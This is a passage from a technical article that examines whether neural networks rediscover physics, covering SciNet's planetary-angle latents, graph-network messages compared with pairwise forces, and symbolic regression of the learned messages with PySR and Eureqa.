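This has a single solution because Earth's orbit lies inside Mars's orbit, so a line of sight from Earth crosses it only once. For Venus, two angles from a single week would usually leave two possible positions.

### Why a constant update favours these angles

Suppose the predictions are exact, and let *g*(*φ*ᴇ, *φ*ᴍ) be the latents that the encoder computes for a starting week. One week later, the network has the latents *g* + *b*. If it started afresh in that later week, the encoder would compute new latents, and the decoder would have to give the same answer from them. If different latents always give different answers, apart from full turns, then the two sets of latents must be equal:

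*g*(*φ*ᴇ + 6.90°, *φ*ᴍ + 3.67°) = *g*(*φ*ᴇ, *φ*ᴍ) + *b*.

Every linear combination of the two angles satisfies this equation, but some nonlinear functions do too. The quantity *φ*ᴍ − 0.532*φ*ᴇ stays constant as the planets move, because Mars's angular speed is 0.532 times Earth's. A latent could therefore store the cube of this quantity, and its update would be zero.

Two more conditions exclude such functions. The latents must vary continuously with the angles, which keep counting past a full turn instead of resetting to zero, and a full turn of either planet must always change a latent by the same amount. Subtracting from *g* the linear function that changes by those amounts leaves a remainder that repeats after every full turn of either planet. The remainder also changes by a constant amount each week. That amount must be zero, because a continuous function that repeats cannot keep growing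 or shrinking. If no whole-number relation links the two weekly steps and the full turn, the planets eventually come arbitrarily close to every pair of angles. The remainder is continuous and stays the same along their path, so it must be the same everywhere, and *g* is linear apart from a constant.

The loss does not enforce the condition on full turns, so the constant update favours linear combinations of the angles without guaranteeing them. Any invertible mixture works equally well because the decoder can undo it, as with the particle's starting position and speed. For example, latents of *φ*ᴇ + *φ*ᴍ and *φ*ᴇ − *φ*ᴍ would advance by a steady 10.57° and 3.23° a week.

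A summary box in the paper lists the latents' contents as the two angles themselves, but the main text and the plots' caption describe linear combinations of the angles. The two angles vary almost independently over 70 years, yet the penalty on dependence between latents did not separate them. This makes it less certain that the penalty caused the separation of the pendulum's parameters.

Intervening on the latents can partly undo the mixing. The Sun's predicted direction depends only on *φ*ᴇ, so a researcher can find a change in the latents that alters only *φ*ᴍ by looking for one that shifts the predicted direction of Mars but not of the Sun.

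### What the design supplied

The bottleneck here is the update rule, which can only add a constant. This leaves the encoder and decoder to convert between Earth-based and Sun-based angles. The latents do not compress the input, since the encoder takes in two numbers and outputs two. With an unrestricted update, they could therefore copy the Earth-based angles, and the update could convert them to Sun-based angles, advance them by a week and convert them back.

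The limit of two latents is as important as the constant update. With three, the network could keep the two starting angles from Earth unchanged and use the third latent to count the weeks. Each update would add zero to both angles and one to the count, and the decoder could compute everything else. This works for any system whose future follows from its starting state, so a constant update favours Sun-based angles only when the network has no spare latent for counting time.

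Iten and colleagues acknowledge that many systems may have no representation with such a simple update rule. They suggest defining a measure of the rule's complexity and trying increasingly complex rules until the predictions are accurate. This search would also have to limit the number of latents, because the simplest rule would always be enough if there were an extra latent.

The circular orbits also matter. Mars's real orbit has an eccentricity of about 0.093, so its angle around the Sun advances unevenly, by between 3.1° and 4.4° a week, and fastest when the planet is closest to the Sun. The mean anomaly, by contrast, advances steadily. It is the fraction of the orbital period since Mars was last closest to the Sun, multiplied by 360°, and it can differ from the true angle, measured from the same point, by almost 11°. A constant update favours a steadily advancing phase, which matches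 the angle around the Sun only if the orbit is circular. On an elliptical orbit, it would favour the mean anomaly, and the decoder would have to convert that into a position.

### Learning the update

Li and colleagues extended SciNet so that it no longer assumes steady motion. A small network takes the current values of the latents and computes how fast each one is changing, and a numerical solver integrates the resulting differential equation. They used the same setup of 3,665 weekly observations and circular orbits, and had the model output the angles at 50 successive moments.

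Two latents were enough, since the loss was much lower than with one and only slightly higher than with three or four. The two latents were again linear combinations of the planets' two angles around the Sun, and the learned speeds were nearly constant. The average relative error was 0.03 for the linear fit to the latents and 0.1 for the speeds, the largest speed error among the paper's four examples.

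This is better evidence than the original experiment gave that training tends towards latents that advance steadily. The network could have kept the Earth-based angles and learned their uneven speeds, because those two angles determine how fast both change. One possible reason it did not is that the decoder was larger than the network for the speeds, with two layers of 30 neurons against two of 16, so the conversion may have been easier to learn in the decoder. Varying the two sizes would test this.

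Li and colleagues also trained their model on noncircular orbits, but with different data. The network received a light body's starting distance from a heavy one and had to predict its distance at 100 later moments. The 1,000 simulated orbits included ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. Two latents were again enough, and they matched linear combinations of the distance *r* and its rate of change d*r*/d*t*.

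The theory did not require this result either, because the starting distance and a clock would also have determined every later distance, and both would have followed a simpler equation. But the linear fit is a weaker test here than for the planets. Only the starting distance varied between orbits, so the data at any given moment form a curve, and a plane fits a curve more easily than it fits points spread over an area.

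To separate the two quantities, Li and colleagues required the second latent to be the rate of change of the first. The first latent then matched *r* and the second matched d*r*/d*t*, each up to scale and shift. The constraint helps but does not guarantee this match, since *r*² and its rate of change would also satisfy it.

### Elliptical orbits and real observations

Later work has used more realistic planetary data, but none of the tests below applies a network with two latents and a constant update to Earth-based angles from elliptical orbits.

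In *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets*, Zhang, Liu and Tu (2021) calculated orbits from real starting positions using Newton's law of gravity. They trained an ordinary recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict a planet's next position relative to Earth from the previous ten. Including the Sun's positions lowered the squared error for Mars from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, while including Jupiter's instead made the predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a hint that the solar system is heliocentric. But the Sun's position relative to Earth is Earth's position relative to the Sun with the sign reversed, so the improvement shows that knowing Earth's position helps. It doesn't show how the network represents Mars.

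In other studies, the researchers change the viewpoint themselves. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) fitted a network to 28 observations of Mars already expressed as an angle and a distance from the Sun. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues applied symbolic regression to positions of Mars and the Sun for 1601 and 1602 from NASA's Horizons system. They searched for formulas for the distance between Mars and the Sun, using coordinates centred on Earth, the Sun and Mars in separate runs, and kept those that best balanced accuracy and simplicity.

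With *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates, seven of the nine formulas they kept were centred on the Sun. With angles and apparent sizes, none of the four were. The simplest Sun-centred formula was

*r* = √(*x*² + 1.178*y*²),

which Khoo and colleagues compare to the equation of an ellipse. It is also close to Pythagoras's theorem for a tilted plane in which *z* is about 0.42*y*, and that would hold for an orbit of any shape in the plane. The formula is therefore evidence that the orbit is flat, but not that it is elliptical.

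In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained neural networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One network learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations and interpolated between them, but gave no orbital parameters. A second version was restricted to elliptical orbits around the Sun that sweep out equal areas in equal times, so it only had to find the parameters. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn questions how much credit the learned parameters deserve, since the design limited the search to a family of orbits already known to be suitable.

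### The comparison with Copernicus

Trained only on angles seen from Earth, the encoder learned to replace Mars's irregular motion with a steady one, using a conversion that depends on the relative sizes of the two orbits. This is part of what Copernicus did, but it is a narrower result than the one described in 2019, when Nature's *AI Copernicus discovers that Earth orbits the Sun* reported that the algorithm had worked out that it should place the Sun at the centre. Earth's own angle, *φ*ᴇ, required no such conversion, because the Sun's angle as seen from Earth already advances steadily on a circular orbit and differs from *φ*ᴇ only by half a turn.

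The latents also do not determine which body is at the centre. The line from Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows, one of length *R*ᴇ at angle *θ*ₛ and one of length *R*ᴍ at angle *φ*ᴍ. In Copernicus's system, the first arrow runs from a moving Earth to the Sun, and the second runs from the Sun to Mars. Tycho Brahe's system uses the same arrows, but the Sun circles a stationary Earth while Mars circles the Sun. The simplest version of Ptolemy's system adds the arrows in the opposite order, so a point circles Earth at angle *φ*ᴍ and Mars circles that point at angle *θ*ₛ. All three systems use the same two steadily advancing angles and predict the same directions, so an accurate network with these latents is equally consistent with all three.

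Copernicus's system was appealing partly because a single motion of Earth explained the backward loops of all the planets. An experiment with only Mars cannot reproduce that argument. With Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the directions of the planets and the Sun from Earth would depend on four steadily advancing angles, one of them shared by all three planets. A network limited to four latents would have to use the shared angle to predict every planet's loops. Even then, Tycho's system would fit just as well, with the shared angle describing the Sun's motion around Earth.

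## Graph-network messages that match forces

SciNet condenses a whole observation into a few latents, which becomes awkward when many bodies interact, because each body adds to the state. A graph network instead computes a vector, called a message, for each pair of bodies and adds up the messages each body receives. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. When they restricted the messages in the right way, the messages matched the forces between the particles, although the training data contained no forces.

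### From pairs of particles to accelerations

Each particle *i* has a list of features *vᵢ*: its position, velocity, charge and mass. The network predicts the particle's acceleration *âᵢ* in three steps:

*eᵢⱼ* = *φ*(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*)

*sᵢ* = Σⱼ *eᵢⱼ*

*âᵢ* = *ψ*(*vᵢ*, *sᵢ*)

Here *i* is the receiver and *j* is the sender. The message function *φ* and the node function *ψ* are ordinary neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 300 neurons each. The model applies the same *φ* to every pair and the same *ψ* to every particle. Training adjusts both networks together to lower the mean absolute difference between predicted and true accelerations.

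Newtonian mechanics inspired this design, and each part has a counterpart in Newton's second law:

| Graph network | Newton's second law |
|---|---|
| Message *eᵢⱼ* | Force *fᵢⱼ* that particle *j* exerts on particle *i* |
| Sum of messages *sᵢ* | Net force on particle *i* |
| Node function *ψ* | Division by the mass of particle *i* |
| Output *âᵢ* | Acceleration of particle *i* |

The design guarantees only part of this correspondence. The node function takes the receiver's own features directly, but it can get information about the other particles only through the summed messages, so an accurate network must use that sum. The individual messages need not be forces, because *φ* and *ψ* can be almost any functions and a message can have many more components than a force.

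### The simulations and the four networks

Cranmer and colleagues simulated 4 or 8 particles in two and three dimensions. They used six force laws:

- attraction proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance
- attraction proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², as in Newton's law of gravity
- a force proportional to *q*₁*q*₂/*r*² between electric charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ of +1 or −1
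- springs with a rest length of 1
- the same springs with damping
- a force that vanishes at distances below 2

Cranmer and colleagues drew the masses from a log-normal distribution, so about two thirds of them lay between 0.37 and 2.7. The network received one snapshot at a time. During training, they shifted all the particles in a snapshot by the same random amount, which makes the network less likely to rely on absolute positions.

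They trained four versions of the network, which differ only in the messages:

- **Free.** Each message has 100 components, with no restriction.
- **Narrow.** Each message has exactly as many components as the force, 2 or 3.
- **L1.** Each message has 100 components, and the loss includes 0.01 times the sum of their absolute values. The cost per unit stays the same as a component shrinks, so this penalty tends to push unneeded components all the way to zero.
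- **KL.** Each message has 100 components, with the same kind of noise and penalty as SciNet's latents and *β* = 1.

The L1 penalty doesn't guarantee short messages, because the network can shrink them all and scale them back up, as in Li and colleagues' noise-free version of SciNet. Whether the penalty produces short messages depends on how training goes.

### Prediction error and match with the force

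To compare messages with forces, Cranmer and colleagues selected the 2 or 3 message components with the highest variance, or the highest penalty in the KL network. They then fitted each one as a linear combination of the true force's components. Each cell in the table gives the error in predicted acceleration on new simulations, with the R² of this fit in brackets.

| Force law | Free | Narrow | L1 | KL |
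|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.047 (0.032) | 0.046 (1.000) | 0.045 (1.000) | 1.7 (0.883) |
| Springs, 3D | 0.11 (0.036) | 0.11 (0.995) | 0.090 (1.000) | 3.8 (0.214) |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 0.077 (0.000) | 0.069 (1.000) | 0.079 (1.000) | 3.5 (0.796) |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 0.051 (0.000) | 0.050 (1.000) | 0.055 (1.000) | 3.5 (0.332) |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 1.6 (0.004) | 1.6 (0.993) | 1.2 (0.990) | 9.3 (0.770) |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 4.0 (0.002) | 3.6 (0.994) | 3.4 (0.977) | 9.8 (0.214) |
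| Charges, 2D | 49 (0.016) | 50 (0.947) | 52 (0.004) | 60 (0.185) |
| Charges, 3D | 1.2 (0.013) | 0.99 (0.980) | 0.94 (0.002) | 4.2 (0.425) |

On springs in two dimensions, the free, narrow and L1 networks predict almost equally well, with errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. But the force explains only 3% of the variance in the free network's largest message components, and essentially all of it in the other two networks. Prediction error alone is therefore not enough to tell which networks have force-like messages.

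Charges in three dimensions are a starker example of the same point. The L1 network has the lowest error of the four but an R² of only 0.002, while the narrow network predicts slightly worse and has an R² of 0.980. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, attributes results of this kind partly to the "inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". But the free network's messages are also vectors, so the table suggests the restriction matters more than the vector form.

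Restricting the messages did little harm to accuracy, except in the KL network. Across the six force laws in both dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four networks in 8 of 12 cases and tied for the lowest in another. The narrow network was usually slightly less accurate than the L1 network. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), a reviewer asked whether this was simply because the narrow network is smaller. Cranmer and colleagues speculate that the difference is related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights.

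For forces that grow steeply at short distances, R² mainly reflects the close encounters. Under a 1/*r*² law, the force between two particles at distance 0.1 is 100 times what it would be at distance 1, so the pair counts 10,000 times as much in a sum of squares. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, an online notebook that repeats the experiment, therefore calculates R² twice, once with all the points and once without the worst 10% of outliers. The second score is less sensitive to near-collisions, but it leaves out the points that a linear map explains worst.

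### Why a sum favours the force

Cranmer and colleagues give a rough mathematical argument for why narrow messages should match forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass for now, so that the output is the net force. With only one sender, the node function must turn the message into the force:

*ψ*(*vᵢ*, *eᵢⱼ*) = *fᵢⱼ*.

With several senders, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces. Substituting the one-sender case gives

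*ψ*(*vᵢ*, Σⱼ *eᵢⱼ*) = Σⱼ *ψ*(*vᵢ*, *eᵢⱼ*).

For a given receiver, applying *ψ* to the sum of the messages has to give the same result as applying it to each message and then adding. Squaring doesn't have this property, because messages of 1 and 2 give 1 + 4 = 5 when squared separately but 3² = 9 when added first. The only continuous functions that have it are linear, so *ψ* multiplies the summed message by some matrix *A*. If messages and forces have the same number of components and *A* is invertible, then *eᵢⱼ* = *A*⁻¹*fᵢⱼ*, and the message is a linear transformation of the force.

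The argument assumes any number of particles, but the training data contain a fixed number, so the one-sender case never occurs. For the narrow network, a slightly weaker conclusion still holds. Suppose one sender moves while everything else stays fixed. The sum of the messages changes, and the output must change by as much as that sender's force does, wherever the other senders are. A given change in the sum therefore has the same effect from any starting point, so *ψ* is linear apart from a constant. Each message may contain a constant as well as the transformed force, as long as the node function subtracts the total of these constants. Only training on varying numbers of particles would force the constant in each message to be zero.

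A fixed number of particles leaves a bigger loophole for the free network. For example, three senders on a line could each send their position *x*, its square and its cube. For senders at 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 7, 21 and 73. These sums determine the three positions, though not which sender is at which. The node function could therefore compute the positions and then the forces, without any message containing a force. With four senders, three sums would not be enough to determine the positions.

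Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) called this kind of solution cheating in an earlier version of the work, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, and looked for signs of it. They trained networks with messages of various lengths on 4 or 6 bodies under a 1/*r*² law in three dimensions, then tested them with other numbers of bodies. With more than three message components, the error rose sharply as they added bodies, while networks with two or three components generalized better. This fits the idea that networks with longer messages computed part of the force in the node function, although the errors alone aren't enough to tell how the networks divided the calculation.

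Equal dimensions make the matrix square but don't guarantee that it is invertible. We can infer that it is invertible if the network predicts forces accurately, because the outputs of a non-invertible matrix would all lie on a line or a plane, and the network could not predict forces that point in every direction.

The argument assumes perfect prediction, which no trained network achieves. It does not bound how far the messages can deviate from a linear function of the force when the predictions are slightly wrong. The R² values are needed to show how close to linear the messages are, and for the narrow network they range from 0.947 to 1.000.

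### What the argument leaves open

The argument holds for one receiver at a time, so the matrix can differ from receiver to receiver. Without the simplification of ignoring mass, an exact narrow network trained on a fixed number of particles can have any messages of the form

*eᵢⱼ* = *B*(*vᵢ*) *fᵢⱼ* + *c*(*vᵢ*),

where *B* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a vector, and both may depend on the receiver's features. The node function knows those features and can undo both.

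Mass is the simplest example. Suppose a receiver of mass 2 and a sender of mass 3 attract each other at distance 1 with a force of *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the receiver's mass:

| Message | Value | What the node function does | Predicted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | 6 | Divides by the receiver's mass | 3 |
| Acceleration, *m*₂/*r*² | 3 | Passes it on unchanged | 3 |

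The trained networks appear to have chosen the acceleration. When Cranmer and colleagues fitted a formula to the largest message component of a narrow network trained on the 1/*r*² law in three dimensions, they obtained

(0.021 *m*₂Δ*x* − 0.077 *m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the differences in the particles' coordinates. The formula contains the sender's mass but not the receiver's. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, repeated the experiment with the software package of that name and also found no receiver's mass in the formulas for the 1/*r* and 1/*r*² laws. They explain that the two divisions of labour are mathematically equivalent.

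If a message were proportional to *m*₂/*r* and the fit compared it with the full force, *m*₁*m*₂/*r*, the receiver's mass would act as random noise. For the log-normal masses in these simulations, R² would be only about 0.37 if the receiver's mass is independent of everything else. The R² table reports 1.000 for the 1/*r* law, so the comparison almost certainly left out the receiver's mass. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues explicitly wrote the "true force" for the 1/*r* law with the sender's mass alone. In the rows for the 1/*r* and 1/*r*² laws, the messages therefore match the acceleration that each sender causes, which is its gravitational field at the receiver.

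With springs, by contrast, the formula contained no mass. The spring force doesn't depend on mass, so the message was the force itself, up to a linear map, and the node function had to divide by the receiver's mass. In both cases the message omits the receiver's mass, which the node function can supply, so the same design gave forces under one law and accelerations under another.

The same freedom could explain the L1 network's failure on charges. A message proportional to *q*₂/*r*², pointing along the line between the particles, would be the sender's electric field at the receiver. The node function could multiply it by the receiver's charge and divide by the receiver's mass to get the acceleration. But the receiver's charge is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the field points along the force for half the receivers and against it for the rest. A single linear fit over all receivers would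 then have an R² of about zero, even though the message and the receiver's charge together determine the force exactly.

Cranmer and colleagues don't say why the L1 network failed, and the published results don't show the reason. The network may instead have spread the force over more components than the fit included. Fitting the messages separately for positive and negative receivers would distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the fit within groups of receivers with similar mass and charge would also show how much *B* and *c* vary.

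Damping shows the role of *c*. In the simulations, the drag on a particle depends only on its own motion. The network can put the drag in the node function or spread it over the messages in any proportion, so the data cannot determine how much of it belongs to each pair. Cranmer and colleagues report prediction errors for the damped springs, but no R² against the force.

### Where the free network may hold the force

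The free network's low R² does not show that the force is missing from its messages. Suppose the force along one axis is *f*, and that *u* is some other quantity that varies just as much and independently. Consider a message with two components:

*e*₁ = *f* + 10*u* and *e*₂ = 10*u*.

The node function can recover exactly the net force by subtracting the summed second components from the summed first components. Yet *f* explains only about 1% of the variance of *e*₁ and none of the variance of *e*₂, because the force equals the difference between the components, which varies far less than either of them.

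Each message in the free network has 100 components, while the force has only two or three. If the node function is linear, messages can vary in at least 97 independent directions without affecting any prediction, and nothing in the network's loss directly penalizes such variation. Selecting the components with the highest variance may therefore select mostly variation that the network doesn't use.

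A probe that predicts the force from all 100 message components would be more informative than one that predicts the largest components from the force. A high score would show that the force is decodable from the messages, and changing the messages along the direction the probe found would test whether the network uses it. The published R² values support only the narrower claim that one cannot read the force off the free network's largest components.

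In one case in Tan and colleagues' replication, the largest components clearly missed part of the force. In their free network trained on two-dimensional springs, the formulas for the two largest components both had the form of the spring law but contained only Δ*y*. The network still predicted the accelerations well, so information about the force in the *x* direction must have reached the node function through other components.

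### Fixing the node function

Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, argue that a linear correlation between messages and forces is necessary but not sufficient for the messages to be the forces. They trained graph networks with the narrow design on four of the same kinds of force: springs, charges, the 1/*r* law and a discontinuous force. They measured the difference between each message and the true force. They also tested whether the messages between two particles were equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires of forces.

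The narrow network predicted accelerations well but failed both tests. Han and colleagues' remedy, PIG'N'PI, replaces the trained node function with Newton's second law:

*âᵢ* = *sᵢ*/*mᵢ*.

This removes the freedom in *B* and *c*. If the predictions are exact, the messages to each receiver must add up to the net force for every arrangement of the senders. Because the senders can move independently, each message can differ from the force only by a constant for that receiver. Those constants must also add up to zero, so each is zero, and the message equals the force in the right units and direction.

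PIG'N'PI predicted accelerations slightly better than the narrow network, but its errors in the pairwise forces were two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Its predicted forces also obeyed Newton's third law, and it kept its advantage when Han and colleagues moved from 8 particles to 12. When they tested both networks on simulated liquid argon with 258 atoms, PIG'N'PI's error was less than half the narrow network's for acceleration and less than a hundredth for force.

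These results are compatible with Cranmer and colleagues' R² values near 1 because the two tests measure different things. A message equal to the force rotated by 30 degrees and doubled in size has an R² of 1, but its plain difference from the force is large. Part of the narrow network's failure is therefore expected from the linearity argument.

The messages between pairs of particles were not equal and opposite, as forces must be under Newton's third law. A fixed linear map from forces to messages cannot explain this, because rotating or rescaling all the forces in the same way would leave each pair equal and opposite. Either the map varied with the receiving particle, the messages contained an added constant, or they were inaccurate. Differences in mass or charge cannot have caused the failure in the argon simulation, where all atoms have the same mass and no charge.

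Han and colleagues also tried penalizing the narrow network for violating action and reaction. This improved its forces, but they remained much less accurate than PIG'N'PI's, as one would expect if a common rotation or rescaling was part of the problem. When they changed the function that each artificial neuron applies, the narrow network predicted accelerations somewhat better, but its messages became considerably less consistent with the physics. The comparison of the four networks had also shown that better predictions did not mean better forces.

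Fixing the node function requires the researcher to know more in advance. PIG'N'PI needs the particles' masses and assumes Newton's second law, whereas Cranmer and colleagues' networks could in principle learn how the net influence on a particle determines its motion.

### Finding the number of components

To use the narrow network, the researcher must know how many components the force has. This is easy for particles in ordinary space but may not be for an unknown interaction. The L1 penalty is one way to find the number. A video of training on two-dimensional springs shows the messages becoming sparser until the two largest components are almost exactly linear combinations of the force components. Cranmer and colleagues also trained an L1 network to predict the density around dark matter clumps, a problem with no known exact law. One message component had a standard deviation of about 0.01,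 while the other 99 had standard deviations below 0.00000001, so the network was passing a single number per pair.

Tan and colleagues instead remove components during training. Their method periodically runs 10,240 examples through the message function, finds the components that vary least and permanently sets them to zero. The removals end 65% of the way through training, and the rest of the network continues to adapt. A component with low variance can still be important, as the difference between *e*₁ and *e*₂ illustrates, but the gradual schedule gives the network time to move the information elsewhere.

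They compared this pruned network with the other four on four particles in two dimensions. The first four rows of the table give the errors in predicted acceleration. The last row shows how many of the eight message components they examined, two per force law, yielded a formula of the right form.

| | Free | Narrow | L1 | KL | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.20 | 19.12 | 18.06 | 39.80 | 19.40 |
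| 1/*r* | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 15.40 | 0.28 |
| 1/*r*² | 24.07 | 25.25 | 21.67 | 57.80 | 23.77 |
| Springs | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 7.29 | 0.23 |
| Right form, out of 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The count is generous because Tan and colleagues accept formulas that have a small extra constant or lack one coordinate. The pruned network still matched the narrow one by this count, with similar errors except on springs. On charges, the formula for one of the pruned network's components contained the product of both charges, so the receiver's charge did enter the message in that case.

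The replication also shows that the outcome varies between trainings. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues recovered none of the four force laws from the free network, but in the replication half of its components had the right form. The L1 network, which had previously failed on charges, produced one correct component out of two. The KL network again predicted poorly. Tan and colleagues switched off its noise for testing, so that noise cannot explain the high error. The penalty, or the noise during training, had probably made the messages too coarse.

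Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the number of components beforehand, but as they describe it, pruning continues until the number matches that of the system, and they give no rule for recognizing that point from the data. The 2019 version of the work suggested a more explicit method, which is to train networks with messages of different lengths and look for the length at which the error changes sharply. Iten and colleagues counted the parameters of a quantum state this way. The method requires several trainings, but the stopping point would be determined from the data.

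## Turning learned messages into formulas

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared the messages with the true forces to show that they matched. A researcher studying an unknown interaction has no true forces to compare with, only a table with one row per pair of particles, listing the particles' properties and the message the network computed. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the message from those properties.

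### How the search works

A program can store a formula as a tree. For 2*x* + 3, the top node is the plus sign. One branch leads to the 3 and the other to a multiplication sign, which branches to the 2 and the *x*. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes, which is five here.

There are too many trees to try them all, especially since constants can take any value. Most programs therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and improves it by trial and error. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the open-source program PySR, which by default works like this:

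1. It creates 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas.
2. In each population, it draws 12 formulas at random and ranks them by error and complexity. The best one wins with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't win, the next best gets the same chance, and so on.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy at random, for example by altering a constant, swapping a plus for a minus, or adding or deleting a branch. In 1% of cases, it instead takes two winners and exchanges branches between them.
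4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one instead could let an early success take over.
5. After 300,000 such changes, it simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard optimizer.
6. It records the most accurate formula at each complexity, copies some formulas between populations, and returns to step 2.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because the search can reach some useful formulas only through a redundant one. For example, *x*·*x* − *x*·*x* equals zero, but changing one *x* to *y* gives *x*·*x* − *x*·*y*. During the search, PySR also adapts its complexity penalty, making it higher for complexities that are already common in the population, so short and long formulas keep evolving side by side.

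### Choosing a formula from the list

The search produces a list of candidates, each more complex and more accurate than the one before. Accuracy alone would always favour the longest. Cranmer and colleagues instead choose the candidate with the highest score:

score = [ln(previous error) − ln(error)] / (complexity − previous complexity),

where "previous" refers to the next simpler candidate on the list. Because of the logarithm, halving the error counts equally whether the error was large or small.

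The table applies this rule to the candidates they published for the narrow network trained on the 1/*r* law in two dimensions, leaving out the simplest ones. They found the candidates with an older program, Eureqa. Here *m*₂ is the sender's mass, and the error is the mean absolute difference between the formula and the message.

| Complexity | Candidate | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δ*x*/*r* | 68.3 | 0.23 |
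| 8 | −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6*m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δ*y* − 15.6*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| **16** | **(4.59*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*²** | **0.466** | **0.84** |
| 18 | (4.55*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | (4.58*m*₂Δ*y* − Δ*x* − 15.2*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.227 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 22 | (4.53*m*₂Δ*y* − 1.53Δ*x* − 15.0*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.209 | 0.378 | 0.00 |

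The selected formula has the right form. Under a 1/*r* law, the sender's pull has components proportional to *m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² and *m*₂Δ*y*/*r*², and the message component is a fixed combination of the two. The longer candidates add a constant and an extra Δ*x* term, which together lower the error by only another 19%.

The rule doesn't always give such a clear answer. On the published list for the 1/*r*² law, −142*m*₂Δ*y*/*r*³ scores 0.44, and a formula that also includes Δ*x* scores 0.42. The rule would therefore choose the formula without Δ*x*, although the one with it reduces the error from 160 to 18. It makes sense to look at the whole list rather than only the top-scoring formula.

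### Why the bottleneck makes the search feasible

Suppose an output is a function *f* of a sum over 100 objects, and each object contributes *g* of its own properties. The data do not contain the values of *g*, so a search that uses the data alone has to test *f* and *g* in combination. With a billion candidates for each function, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. A network with the same structure supplies the missing values, so a researcher can record the inputs and outputs of each part of the network and run two separate searches over a billion formulas each. At a million formulas per second, the separate searches would take about half an hour and the combined search about 32,000 years.

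This saving requires few numbers to pass between the two parts. The free network's messages have 100 components, so a researcher might need 100 formulas for the messages and then a formula with 100 inputs for the node function. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) therefore limits messages to one or two components when it uses graph networks to find equations for quantities that vary in space and time.

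Cranmer and colleagues also applied Eureqa directly to the features of all the particles in a six-body system with a 1/*r*² law, searching for a formula for the acceleration of particle 2 in the *x* direction. The search converged on a formula that contained coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6, but not the position of particle 2 or any masses. It fitted the data very poorly.

The graph network helps because its designers already knew that the output depends on a sum over pairs. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) looks for such structure after training. It fits a network to the data and uses the network's exact derivatives to test whether the target splits into simpler parts. For example, if a smooth function *f*(*x*, *y*) has a mixed derivative ∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*y* that is zero everywhere, then *f* is the sum of a function of *x* and a function of *y*. The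 formula search can then work on each part separately.

### Which networks gave the right formula

Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on the most important message component of each network. For this comparison they switched to PySR, which let them use the same settings and number of steps every time. The results were the same in two and three dimensions, so each row of the table covers two experiments.

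| Force law | Free | Narrow | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | no | yes | no | no |
| 1/*r* | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/*r*² | no | yes | yes | no |
| Springs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total, out of 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

For the free, narrow and L1 networks, the search succeeded exactly where the linear fit to the force had an R² above 0.9. The KL network doesn't follow this pattern. The search found the right formula for springs in three dimensions, where R² was 0.214, but not for the 1/*r*² law in two dimensions, where it was 0.770. This may be because the search used only one component, while the linear fits covered two or three.

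The springs result also depended on the search for a formula. Eureqa's formula for the KL network in three dimensions was 0.57Δ*y* + 0.32Δ*z*, which has no rest-length term. Cranmer and colleagues list it as a failure, but their success table, made with PySR, counts the same case as a success. They found that the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple if Eureqa had enough time.

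For the L1 network on springs in two dimensions, the formula was

1.36Δ*y* + 0.60Δ*x* − (0.60Δ*x* + 1.37Δ*y*)/*r* − 0.0025.

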